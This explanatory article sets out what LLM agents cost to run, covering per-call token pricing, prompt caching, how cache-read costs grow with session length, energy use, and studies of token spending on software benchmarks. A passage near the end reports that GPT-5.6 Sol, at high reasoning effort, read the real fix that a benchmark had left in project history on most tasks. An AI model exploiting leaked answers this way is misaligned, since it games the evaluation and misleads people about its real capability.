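# What It Costs to Run a Large Language Model at Every Step of an Agent

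## How an agent's loop works and how each call is priced

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools that let the model act, for example by running a command, opening a file or searching the web. On each turn of the loop, the model receives the text of everything that has happened so far and writes its next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each turn, made up of one model call and any actions that follow from it, is called a step. All the steps of one attempt at a task make up an episode, which can last from a few seconds to several days.

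Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Most agent developers rent inference from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which charges for every call. The bill for an episode therefore depends on the number of steps, the amount of text the model must read at each step and the model's prices. Failed episodes add to the bill because someone usually has to run them again. Many safety measures for agents also add inference charges, such as having a second model review each action before it happens or taking a vote among several copies of the same model.

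### Four calls to fix one test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test checks a function that returns the number of days in a month. It expects 28 for February 1900, but the function returns 29 because its author forgot that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

On the first call, the program sends the model its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the developer's request. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the program executes it. On the second call, the program sends everything from the first call again, followed by the command and the test report, which shows a 29 where a 28 should be. The model writes a request to read the file that contains the function. The third call includes all of this plus the contents of the file, and the model writes a corrected line and a command to rerun the tests. The fourth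 call adds the new report, in which every test passes. The model then writes a sentence to the developer without calling a tool, so the loop ends.

The program that does this can be very short. The company exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, gives a working outline in about ten lines of code. The only significant check is whether the model's output contains tool calls. If so, the program runs the tools and sends back the results. Otherwise, it waits for the user.

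Providers measure all of this text in tokens, the units in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, which makes an average web page about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000. In tokens, the repair might look like this (the counts are invented, but realistic in size):

| Call | New text since the previous call | Total input | Output |
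|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, request: 6,000 | 6,000 | 100 (run the tests) |
| 2 | The command and the test report: 1,000 | 7,000 | 100 (open the file) |
| 3 | The request for the file, and the file: 3,000 | 10,000 | 400 (correct the line, run the tests) |
| 4 | The correction and the new report: 1,000 | 11,000 | 100 (message to the developer) |

Many real calls add less than these do. In exe.dev's traffic, the median call took in about 285 new tokens and produced about 100, though both figures varied widely between calls. The opening 6,000 tokens are plausible because tool descriptions count as input, and Anthropic's standard set of tools for operating a web browser takes up about 6,600 tokens by itself.

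The same text can produce different token counts in different models, because models split text differently. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran the same long prompt through Anthropic's new small model and its predecessor. The new model used about 1.25 times as many tokens, which he called a hidden price increase. Comparing models by price per token therefore requires some care.

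### Why the history goes out again each time

The text that a model receives on one call is its context. The model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, are fixed during training and do not change when it answers a request. If the third call contained only the file, the model would have no record of the failed test or the request to fix it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, explains that each new prompt in a longer conversation includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns, so the prompt grows with the conversation.

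A provider could store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it with each call. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, OpenAI decided against this for Codex, partly to support customers who require that OpenAI retain none of their data. Storing the text would not have removed the main expense, since the model still has to take the history into account on every call. Google Cloud's live voice service, for example, charges for the tokens of past turns again on each new turn.

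Every model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call. Anthropic's current models accept up to a million tokens, but OpenAI points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer a single request and could exhaust its window.

### Reading the input, writing the output

A model call has two phases that use the hardware very differently. In the first, prefill, the model processes the input tokens. They are all available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of them in parallel. In the second, decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

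To process a token, the chip combines the model's weights with the numbers that represent that token, which requires first moving the weights from memory to the arithmetic units. One transfer is enough for thousands of tokens during prefill. During decoding, each transfer produces only one token per request, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory.

In a simplified example, a model has 100 billion one-byte weights and runs on hardware that moves 5 terabytes per second and performs a quadrillion operations per second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 200 billion operations, so reading the third call's 10,000 input tokens would take about two seconds. Writing each token requires moving all 100 gigabytes of weights, which takes a fiftieth of a second, so the 400 output tokens would take eight seconds. Writing 10,000 tokens would take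 200 seconds, a hundred times as long as reading the same number.

Providers narrow this gap by decoding for many customers at once, so that each transfer of the weights yields one token for every customer in the group. This is probably a large part of why output usually costs about five times as much as input, rather than a hundred times. Excess memory movement and inefficient data layouts can still leave GPUs, the chips that run most models, idle, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level code that runs on those chips, and this and related improvements cut the cost of serving its models by 20%.

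A larger model costs more per token for the same reason. A model with ten times the weights needs about ten times the arithmetic and memory traffic, and the provider needs more chips to hold it. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, so their cost depends more on the weights in use than on the total. Prices also reflect margins and competition, which outsiders cannot separate from cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its weaker predecessor, Fable 5.1.

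Most current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. The hardware produces these tokens the same way it produces visible ones, so providers bill them as output. Google Cloud, for example, has one output price that covers both response and reasoning. Many models let the developer choose how much reasoning to ask for. According to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, more effort leaves the price per token unchanged but can change the number of tokens. Willison asked Claude Haiku 5.5 for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at several effort settings. The lowest took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. The highest took 5 minutes and 9 seconds, used 67,647 output tokens and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. At Fable 5.2's output price, the same number of tokens would have cost $2.71. In an agent, the reasoning can also become input.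 Codex, according to InfoQ (2026), appends it to the prompt for the next call.

Slow output matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's calls have to happen in sequence. The model has to see a file before it can correct it. Developers can pay for faster output, and Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. There are also discounts for slower responses, but they suit agents poorly. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 30% discount on some models for customers willing to wait up to two hours for a response. If each of the four calls in the leap-year repair took the full two hours, correcting that one line would take eight hours.

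### The stored state behind prompt caching

The model must use the whole history on each call, but the hardware does not have to reprocess all of it. When a model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for that token, called a key and a value. For each later token, the model uses the keys of all the earlier tokens to calculate how relevant each one is, then mixes in their values in proportion to that relevance. The software keeps the keys and values in memory for the length of a call, in a store called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the entire context for every token it wrote.

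Prompt caching means keeping this store after the call ends. It works because a token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change the keys and values of the earlier text. In the third call of the repair, the first 7,000 tokens are identical to the input of the second call, so the provider can load the stored results and process only the 3,000 new tokens.

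The match has to be exact from the first token onward. If the program changes a word near the beginning, for example by putting the current time in the instructions, the stored results for everything after that word can't be reused. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Agent Loop*, therefore advises Codex users not to edit AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, during a session. The cache never covers the newest tool result on the call that first includes it, or the output, which the model has to generate on every call.

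The cache takes up a lot of memory. In a model with 80 layers, where each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per token at two bytes per number, the cache needs about 330 kilobytes per token. The 10,000 tokens of the third call would fill 3.3 gigabytes, about 80,000 times the size of the text itself. A provider with many thousands of customers cannot keep all their caches in the fast memory of its chips. It can move caches to cheaper storage and fetch them back, which takes time but much less computation than rebuilding them. Even with a reused cache, the chip must read the whole cache again for every token it generates during decoding.

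Providers charge for these costs in different ways. Google charges for cache storage by the hour. For its small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, keeping a million tokens in the cache costs $1.00 per hour. Processing those tokens as fresh input costs $0.30, while reading them from the cache costs $0.03. Each read saves $0.27, so an hour of storage saves money only if the tokens are read at least four times. An agent that calls its model every few seconds will reach four reads almost immediately, but a chatbot whose user is away will not.

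Anthropic and OpenAI instead charge a premium when text first enters the cache, and a larger premium for longer storage. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for a write that lasts five minutes and twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. Its reads usually cost a tenth of the input price, so the five-minute write pays off after one read and the one-hour write after two. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for a write that lasts 30 minutes and 2.5 times for one that lasts 12 hours. Google Cloud will introduce a write charge of 1.25 times the input price for some of its Gemini 4 models on January 12, 2027.

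### The price of one call

The table gives standard prices, in dollars per million tokens, for the top models and one small model from each of two providers. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform* and the GPT-6.2 Astra prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, both as of late November 2026. The GPT-6 Luna prices come from OpenAI's developer price list. If a provider sells more than one cache storage period, the cache-write price is for the shortest.

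| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The small models become more expensive per token when an agent's history gets long. Haiku's prices rise fivefold once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. At 272,000 tokens, Luna's input price doubles and its output price rises by half. The price gap between large and small models also depends on the type of token. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Luna for input and output, but only 20 times as much for cache reads, because Anthropic prices Fable's cache reads at a fortieth of its input price.

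The cost of a call is the number of tokens of each type multiplied by the price of that type:

cost = (cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + other input × input price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Some contracts omit a charge. For instance, OpenAI's rate card for business customers has no charge for cache writes in Codex, so new text costs the ordinary input price.

For the third call of the repair, on Fable 5.2, the program reads 7,000 tokens from the cache, writes 3,000 new ones to it and receives 400 tokens of output. The reads cost 0.14 cents, the writes 3 cents and the output 1.6 cents, for a total of 4.74 cents. Without caching, all 10,000 input tokens would be charged at $8 per million and the call would cost 9.6 cents. The call would cost the most, 11.6 cents, if the cache had expired, because the program would have to write all 10,000 tokens to it. This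 would happen if the program needed the developer's permission to open the file and waited more than five minutes for it. On GPT-6 Luna, with the cache intact, the call would cost about 0.06 cents.

Tools can add their own fees. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge one cent per web search, plus the price of the tokens the search returns.

Most of the third call's cost came from a file that the model had not seen before. Late in an episode, most of a call's cost can come from cache reads instead. A call of the median size in exe.dev's traffic, with 285 new tokens and 100 tokens of output, would cost about 2.7 cents on Fable 5.2 if it had a history of 100,000 tokens in the cache. Cache reads would account for three quarters of that, even at a fortieth of the input price.

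## One coding session priced call by call

A developer at exe.dev had the coding agent Shelley build an ordinary software feature and then plotted the cost of every call. The session cost $12.93. Cache reads made up half of the spending by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87%, or about $11.25, by the end. The remaining $1.68 paid for everything the model wrote and everything it read for the first time.

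exe.dev works through its costs with the prices of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model that charges $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cache reads. At that price, $11.25 buys 22.5 million tokens of cache reads, more than twenty times what fits in the context window of Anthropic's current models. The total is so large because every call reads the same history again. Without caching, the same reading would have cost about $112.

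To see whether other sessions behaved this way, exe.dev drew 250 conversations at random from its traffic, for which it keeps token counts but not messages. The cost curves varied a lot. Some agents wrote more code and so spent more on output, others read large parts of a code base, and some waited so long for their users that the cache expired. Among conversations that reached 100,000 tokens, the number of calls it took to get there made a large difference to the cost. exe.dev had been describing the cost of cache reads as quadratic in the length of the context, but corrected itself to say that the cost grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of calls.

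*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own daily work. At list prices the sessions cost about $40,400. Cache reads made up 59.5% of this, other input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The median session cost $0.61, but the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. The exe.dev session was close to the 90th percentile of $13.40, so it was expensive, but sessions like it account for much of what developers spend. The sample comes from a research group's own work, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

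### Adding up the calls

Suppose a session starts with c tokens of instructions and requests, and each call adds d tokens to the history, counting both the model's output and the tool result. The first call takes in c tokens, the second c + d, the third c + 2d, and the Nth c + (N − 1)d. The numbers from 0 to N − 1 add up to N(N − 1)/2, so the input over the whole session is:

total input = Nc + dN(N − 1)/2

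The term Nc covers the opening text, which the program sends N times, and the other term covers everything the session adds after that. When the number of calls doubles, Nc doubles and the other term roughly quadruples.

With c = 20,000 and d = 1,000, a session of 100 calls processes 6.95 million input tokens, of which 2 million are opening text and 4.95 million are accumulated history. A session of 200 calls processes 23.9 million, so doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by 3.4. The value of d is low compared with the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, where steps that lengthened the context added about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average.

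The formula also accounts for exe.dev's correction. Two sessions might both start at 20,000 tokens and end near 100,000. If one gets there in 20 calls that add 4,000 tokens each, its total input is about 1.2 million tokens. If the other takes 160 calls that add 500 tokens each, its total input is 9.6 million tokens, eight times as much.

Many coding agents, including Shelley, don't return tool results above a certain size. exe.dev considers this a mistake, because the model will read the whole file anyway and may take five calls instead of one. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the four extra calls would add about 400,000 tokens of cache reads, which cost 8 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, while putting a 5,000-token file into the cache costs 5 cents.

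Fewer calls are not always better, though. An agent learns from tool results that it has gone wrong, and exe.dev worries that if it checks less often to save money, it may spend the savings going in the wrong direction. exe.dev also suggests starting a new conversation more readily. Two sessions of 100 calls take in 13.9 million tokens, compared with 23.9 million for one session of 200, although the second session has to rebuild whatever context it needs.

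### The bill on Fable 5.2

At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million, the 6.95 million tokens of the 100-call session would cost $55.60 without caching. If all of them came from the cache, at $0.20 per million, they would cost $1.39.

The bill also includes cache writes and output. Over 100 calls, the program writes 119,000 tokens to the cache for $1.19, at $10 per million, and reads the other 6.83 million from it for $1.37. If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds, output costs another $0.80, bringing the session's total to $3.36.

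This calculation includes two charges for the model's output, one when the model writes it and another when it enters the cache on the next call. exe.dev describes its bills this way, and Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in the logs of Claude models and GPT-5.5. They suspect that providers process prompts and generate output on separate machines, and that reprocessing the output is simpler than copying its stored results back.

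The table extends the example to other session lengths. The last column shows what each session would cost if cache reads were a tenth of the input price, the ratio Anthropic used for all its models until September 2026.

| Calls | Context on last call | Total input | Cache reads | Cache writes | Output | Total | Total with reads at a tenth of input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69,000 | 2.2 million | $0.43 | $0.69 | $0.40 | $1.52 | $2.81 |
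| 100 | 119,000 | 6.95 million | $1.37 | $1.19 | $0.80 | $3.36 | $7.45 |
| 200 | 219,000 | 23.9 million | $4.74 | $2.19 | $1.60 | $8.53 | $22.73 |
| 400 | 419,000 | 87.8 million | $17.48 | $4.19 | $3.20 | $24.87 | $77.29 |

The cost of cache writes and output grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. The cost of cache reads grows much faster, rising from 28% of the bill at 50 calls to 70% at 400.

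### The September 2026 price cut

Anthropic lowered the price of cache reads on its top models when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists cache reads at $1.00 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1. The other token prices stayed the same, with input at $10 and output at $50, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported, and cache writes at $12.50. Cache reads on the company's cheaper models at the time, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, still cost a tenth of the input price. On Fable 5.1 they cost a fortieth, and Anthropic kept that ratio when it released Fable 5.2.

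A customer who moves from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and uses the same tokens saves three quarters of what they spent on cache reads. If cache reads were a third of the bill, the total falls by 25%. With the mix of spending in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, it would fall by about 45%.

The exe.dev session would have gained more than either. With cache reads at a fortieth of the input price instead of a tenth, their cost falls from $11.25 to $2.81, and the whole session costs about $4.50. If exe.dev paid Opus 4.5 prices, the same tokens would cost about $7.20 on Fable 5.2, a far stronger model with higher input and output prices.

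Cache reads would still make up 63% of the repriced session. The price cut leaves the quadratic term in place but delays the point at which it matters. In the example above, cache writes and output cost 1.8 cents per call. At $0.20 per million tokens, reads cost more than that once the history passes 90,000 tokens. At a tenth of the input price, they would have done so at 22,500. exe.dev's calculator, which uses Opus 4.5 prices and somewhat different assumptions, gives 20,000.

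### What breaks the cache

These figures hold only if the cache works on every call. It fails if the session pauses too long, if the program edits something early in the history, or if the developer changes models.

If the developer goes to lunch just before the last call of the 100-call session, the five-minute cache expires and the program has to write all 119,000 tokens again for $1.19. With the cache intact, it would have read 118,000 of them for 2.4 cents. The pause adds about $1.16, or a third of the whole session's cost. Cache misses also matter more since the price cut, because a cache write costs 50 times as much as a read on Fable 5.2, up from 12.5 times on Fable 5.

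Pauses of this sort are common. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses began after gaps of five minutes, and that almost every call missed after an hour. Users took a median of 1.4 minutes to reply, but a tenth of the replies took more than 20 minutes. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input when a tool result triggered the call, but 84.4% when a user's message did. Overall, the providers processed 5.3 times as many tokens as they would have with a cache that never expired. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache through every pause would have saved at most 12.8% of the total cost.

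Developers can pay to avoid some of this. Using one-hour cache writes throughout the 100-call session would add 71 cents, less than the cost of one late miss. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the agent's program could refresh the cache while waiting for the user. Anthropic charges the same for a refresh as for a read, so refreshing 119,000 tokens 12 times in an hour would cost about 29 cents.

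Providers have a reason to charge more for longer storage. Zhu and colleagues calculated that extending the expiry time from five minutes to an hour would raise the share of input read from the cache from about 94% to 98.6%, but the provider would need about 2.7 times as much storage for idle sessions.

Shortening the history can cost more than it saves if it changes early events. *EfficientAgent* (2026) reports a test on RTX 3090 GPUs in which software condensed the history this way, and the share of input that came from the cache fell from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%. At Fable 5.2 prices, that drop would raise the average price of input from $0.54 per million tokens to between $4.02 and $5.00, so the software would have to cut total input to about an eighth of its original size before it saved any money.

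Changing models has a similar effect. The cached keys and values come from one model's weights, so another model can't use them and has to process the history from the beginning. Switching to a cheap model for a single call can therefore cost more than staying with an expensive one. At the end of the 100-call session, a normal call on Fable 5.2 costs about 4.2 cents. Sending the same history to Claude Haiku 5.5 for the first time would cost about 7.5 cents at Haiku's higher rates for long prompts. The switch would start to save money around the second consecutive call on Haiku.

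### Time on the chips

The bill is a rather misleading guide to what the hardware is doing. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models of about 30 billion weights on two H100 GPUs. As long as the cache kept working, generating output took 91.0% to 98.6% of the models' running time. But in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, output was only 11.2% of the cost.

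Much of the difference arises because a provider bills for reading the history once per call, while the chips reread it for every output token. At the sizes used in the previous section's examples, the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the cache for a 100,000-token history fills 33 gigabytes. If the chips decode for 20 customers at once, each customer's share of the weмights read is 5 gigabytes per output token. Customers can't share their caches, so the chips must also read the full 33 gigabytes for each customer's token.

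Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, reached a similar result for energy. They derived a formula from the arithmetic and memory traffic inside a model and tested it on measurements of 13 models on H100 GPUs, where its average error was about 12%. The median prompt has grown from around 1,000 tokens in ordinary use to 68,000 in agents, and they estimated that a request of that length takes 13 times as much energy. Caching removes 93% of the energy spent on prefill, but the request still takes 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one. Reading the cache during decoding accounts for 86% of what remains. The formula doesn't account for decoding several requests together, so the ratios may differ on a provider's machines. Still, it suggests that a long cached history adds to the provider's energy use on every call, and that the amount depends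 on how much the model writes as well as how much it reads.

Long histories also limit how many agents can share a machine. In a test with one of the open models, Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents running at once from 15 to 20. The agents' caches no longer fitted in the GPUs' memory, and the share of input read from the cache fell from 99% to 17%. Each agent's output slowed from 30 tokens per second to 17, and to 10 with 25 agents.

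Agents also spend a lot of time running tools. Zhu and colleagues found that the average user request took 4.3 minutes to complete, and that tools accounted for about 60% of that time. Calls that lasted more than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Yuan and colleagues measured a much smaller share for tools, between 2% and 29%, probably in part because their agents worked on benchmark tasks rather than on large projects with slow builds and tests. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of agent and found that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them.

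Chang and colleagues also examined a day of commercial traffic with 178,799 sessions. Many sat idle for minutes or hours between steps while the provider kept their state. In controlled tests, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands used as much as 28 gigabytes of memory per session. Per-token prices reflect little of this, although Anthropic charges a separate 8 cents for each hour a hosted agent's session is running.

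### Energy per task

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed study of what agents demand of data centers, *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*. They found that agents became more accurate with more computation, but the gains shrank quickly. According to KAIST, the South Korean university where they work, agents made on average 9.2 times as many model calls as conventional methods and took up to 153.7 times as long. GPUs sat idle during tool calls for up to 54.5% of the running time. With a model of 70 billion weights, an agent used 348 watt-hours per query, compared with 2.55 for a single answer.

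Researchers at KAIST extrapolate from these figures that agents would need about a gigawatt of power if 71.4 million people each sent one query a day. That assumes a commercial provider would use as much energy per query as the researchers' test system did. In *Energy Use of AI Inference*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue that many public estimates are too high because they extrapolate from limited benchmarks and leave out the efficiency of large deployments.

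In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity used by a whole server running a 27-billion-weight model on two recent Nvidia GPUs. The agent worked through 50 tasks, one at a time, from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each task took about 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours), or about 35 minutes at the server's average power of 1,406 watts. The GPUs drew around 800 watts while the model was working and 150 while it waited for tools. They accounted for only 56% of the server's consumption, so studies that measure the GPUs alone would miss the other 44%.

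Energy per step tended to rise during a task because steps took longer while power stayed about the same. Luo and colleagues think the steps took longer because a longer context takes more time to process. Slower output may also contribute. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, Codex wrote about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context and about 55 with 185,000.

The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server used when answering many short chat prompts at once. Most of that gap has little to do with agents. When Luo and colleagues gave the model math problems one at a time, with no tools, it used 32 times as much energy per token as the busy server. The agent used about twice as much as the model did on those problems, and that difference is a better guide to how much energy long histories and idle time add.

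If a provider could group agents' calls as efficiently as short chats, the 830 watt-hours per task would fall to about 26. It probably can't, because long histories fill the memory that grouping requires, as Yuan and colleagues' test showed. A commercial service running a model of this size likely uses an amount between those two figures. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, even the full 830 watt-hours would cost about 8 cents.

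## Eight models fixing 500 software bugs: where the tokens go

The cost of a session depends heavily on the number of calls, but we can't tell from one developer's session why some runs take so many more calls than others. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt the same 500 problems four times each, for 16,000 runs in all. The problems make up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an agent a bug report and the code from a real open-source project, then runs tests to check the agent's fix. Every model used the same agent program, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2.

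On average, an attempt to fix one of these bugs used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question answered in a single turn, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference and, even with caching, most of the cost.

Bai and colleagues split the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs into stages. The agent used 10% of its calls to set up and reproduce the bug, 30% to search and read code, 34% to edit and debug, 17% to test, and 10% to clean up and summarize. Cache reads were the largest cost in every stage. But in a run the researchers followed call by call, cache reads rose gradually, and the jumps in cost came from calls that added something new, such as a file, a test report or a long script.

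### Four attempts at the same bug

The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Runs varied most on the expensive problems.

Experts had estimated how long each bug would take a professional developer to fix, but their estimates only roughly predicted how many tokens the models used. Of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Of those rated at over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes.

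Agents solved the expensive problems less often, perhaps because those problems were harder. To control for difficulty, Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then leveled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell back at the high end.

This suggests that a run that has already cost far more than usual is no more likely than a cheaper one to end in a correct fix. It doesn't mean that spending more makes an agent worse. A run that goes wrong early has more left to repair, so the extra cost may result from the trouble rather than cause it.

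The expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Among the models that used the most tokens, around half of all file actions were repeats, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited fewer files, with fewer repeats. A repeated view adds a call and puts a second copy of the file into the history. On Claude Fable 5.2, reopening a 5,000-token file halfway through the 100-call session priced earlier would cost about 5 cents to write the copy to the cache and about 5 cents more for the later calls to read it.

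Token use is also only weakly related to results in ordinary work. For *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, their commits (recorded changes to the code) rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Some of that use probably went to research and planning, which commits don't record, so we can't tell from these figures how much was wasted.

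### What failed runs add to the bill

All eight models solved 230 of the 500 problems, and all eight failed on another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 they all failed on than on the 230 they all solved, although ideally an agent would recognize a problem it couldn't solve and stop early. The increase was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

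Bai and colleagues think the likely explanation is that models can't reliably tell when a task is beyond them. A failed test looks much the same whether the agent is one edit from the right fix or unable to find it, so the agent keeps exploring, retrying and rereading. These extra calls also come late in the run, when the history is longest.

Other studies have found the same pattern with different agents. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a series of changing requirements for the same code, compared passing and failing attempts at the same point in the series. The failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as the passing ones. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) covers 35 successive releases of one agent program. Failed tasks used more resources than successful ones, and releases that used more tokens did not solve more tasks.

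Because of this, the average cost of a successful run understates what a working result costs. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) instead divides the tokens from all runs, including failures, by the number of tasks solved. The same calculation in dollars gives the cost per success. If a successful run costs s, a failed run costs f, and a share p of runs succeed, then:

cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

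Suppose a model's successful runs cost $1 each and its failed runs cost $2. If it succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $1.50 on average, counting the failed runs. A second model costs half as much for each kind of run but succeeds only 25% of the time. Each of its successes costs $3.50, of which $3 pays for failed runs.

Cheap models can still cost far less per success on tasks they are able to do. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, gives models 21 small programming tasks with three attempts at each. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 52 of its 63 attempts for $3.31 in total, or about 6 cents per success. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate at 15 times the cost, or about 95 cents per success.

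### Why a lower token price can mean a higher bill

In Bai and colleagues' runs, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly by token use on the problems they all solved and the problems they all failed, so the difference seems to come from how each model works rather than from the difficulty of the problems. A model with half the price per token costs more to run if it uses three times as many tokens.

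All eight models are now out of date. Digital Applied (2026) reports a score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That means Fable 5 failed about 25 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 75 of the 100 that none of the eight models solved. Bai and colleagues also used only one agent program and one benchmark, which limits how far their exact numbers apply elsewhere. But newer results show similarly large differences between models.

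The table below gives some results from Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models*. Cursor makes a code editor, and its benchmark uses what Epoch AI describes as ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real sessions.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70.5% | $17.32 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 66.7% | $3.91 | 48 |
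| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | $1.51 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62.8% | $2.55 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 61.5% | $6.45 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 61.1% | $0.39 | 61 |

Sonnet 5 at maximum effort cost about half as much as Opus 5 at low effort for each token Cursor counted, but it used five times as many tokens. Its total cost was therefore two and a half times as high, and its score was slightly lower. Luna used nearly as many tokens as Sonnet 5 but cost a sixteenth as much because its token prices are much lower. Cursor is a vendor reporting results from its own benchmark, and it warns that small differences in score may not mean much, but the differences in cost are far larger.

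Fable 5.1 cost more per task than Fable 5 at maximum effort, despite the September 2026 cut in cache-read prices. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that the cost rose from $3.14 to $3.76. Fable 5.1 saved about $1.40 per task on cache reads, but it produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and the extra output cost more than the saving. At the next lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and scored 65 instead of 66. But in November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

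Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured the cost of extra reasoning on tasks that the model solved at every effort setting, so the extra reasoning couldn't improve the result. On SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high effort. The number of calls roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, so the added cost came from more input as well as more reasoning.

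The agent used some of the extra effort to look up the real fix, which the benchmark had left in the history of some projects. It read the fix on 75.0% of tasks at extra-high effort, compared with 15.9% at low effort.

Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 with a little. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

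### Asking the agent for an estimate

This variation is more worrying because users often can't predict the cost. Agarwal and colleagues note that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

Bai and colleagues tested whether an agent can predict how many tokens it will use on a task. Before starting, the agent could look through the code and run the existing tests, but it had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The instructions included a worked example of an estimate.

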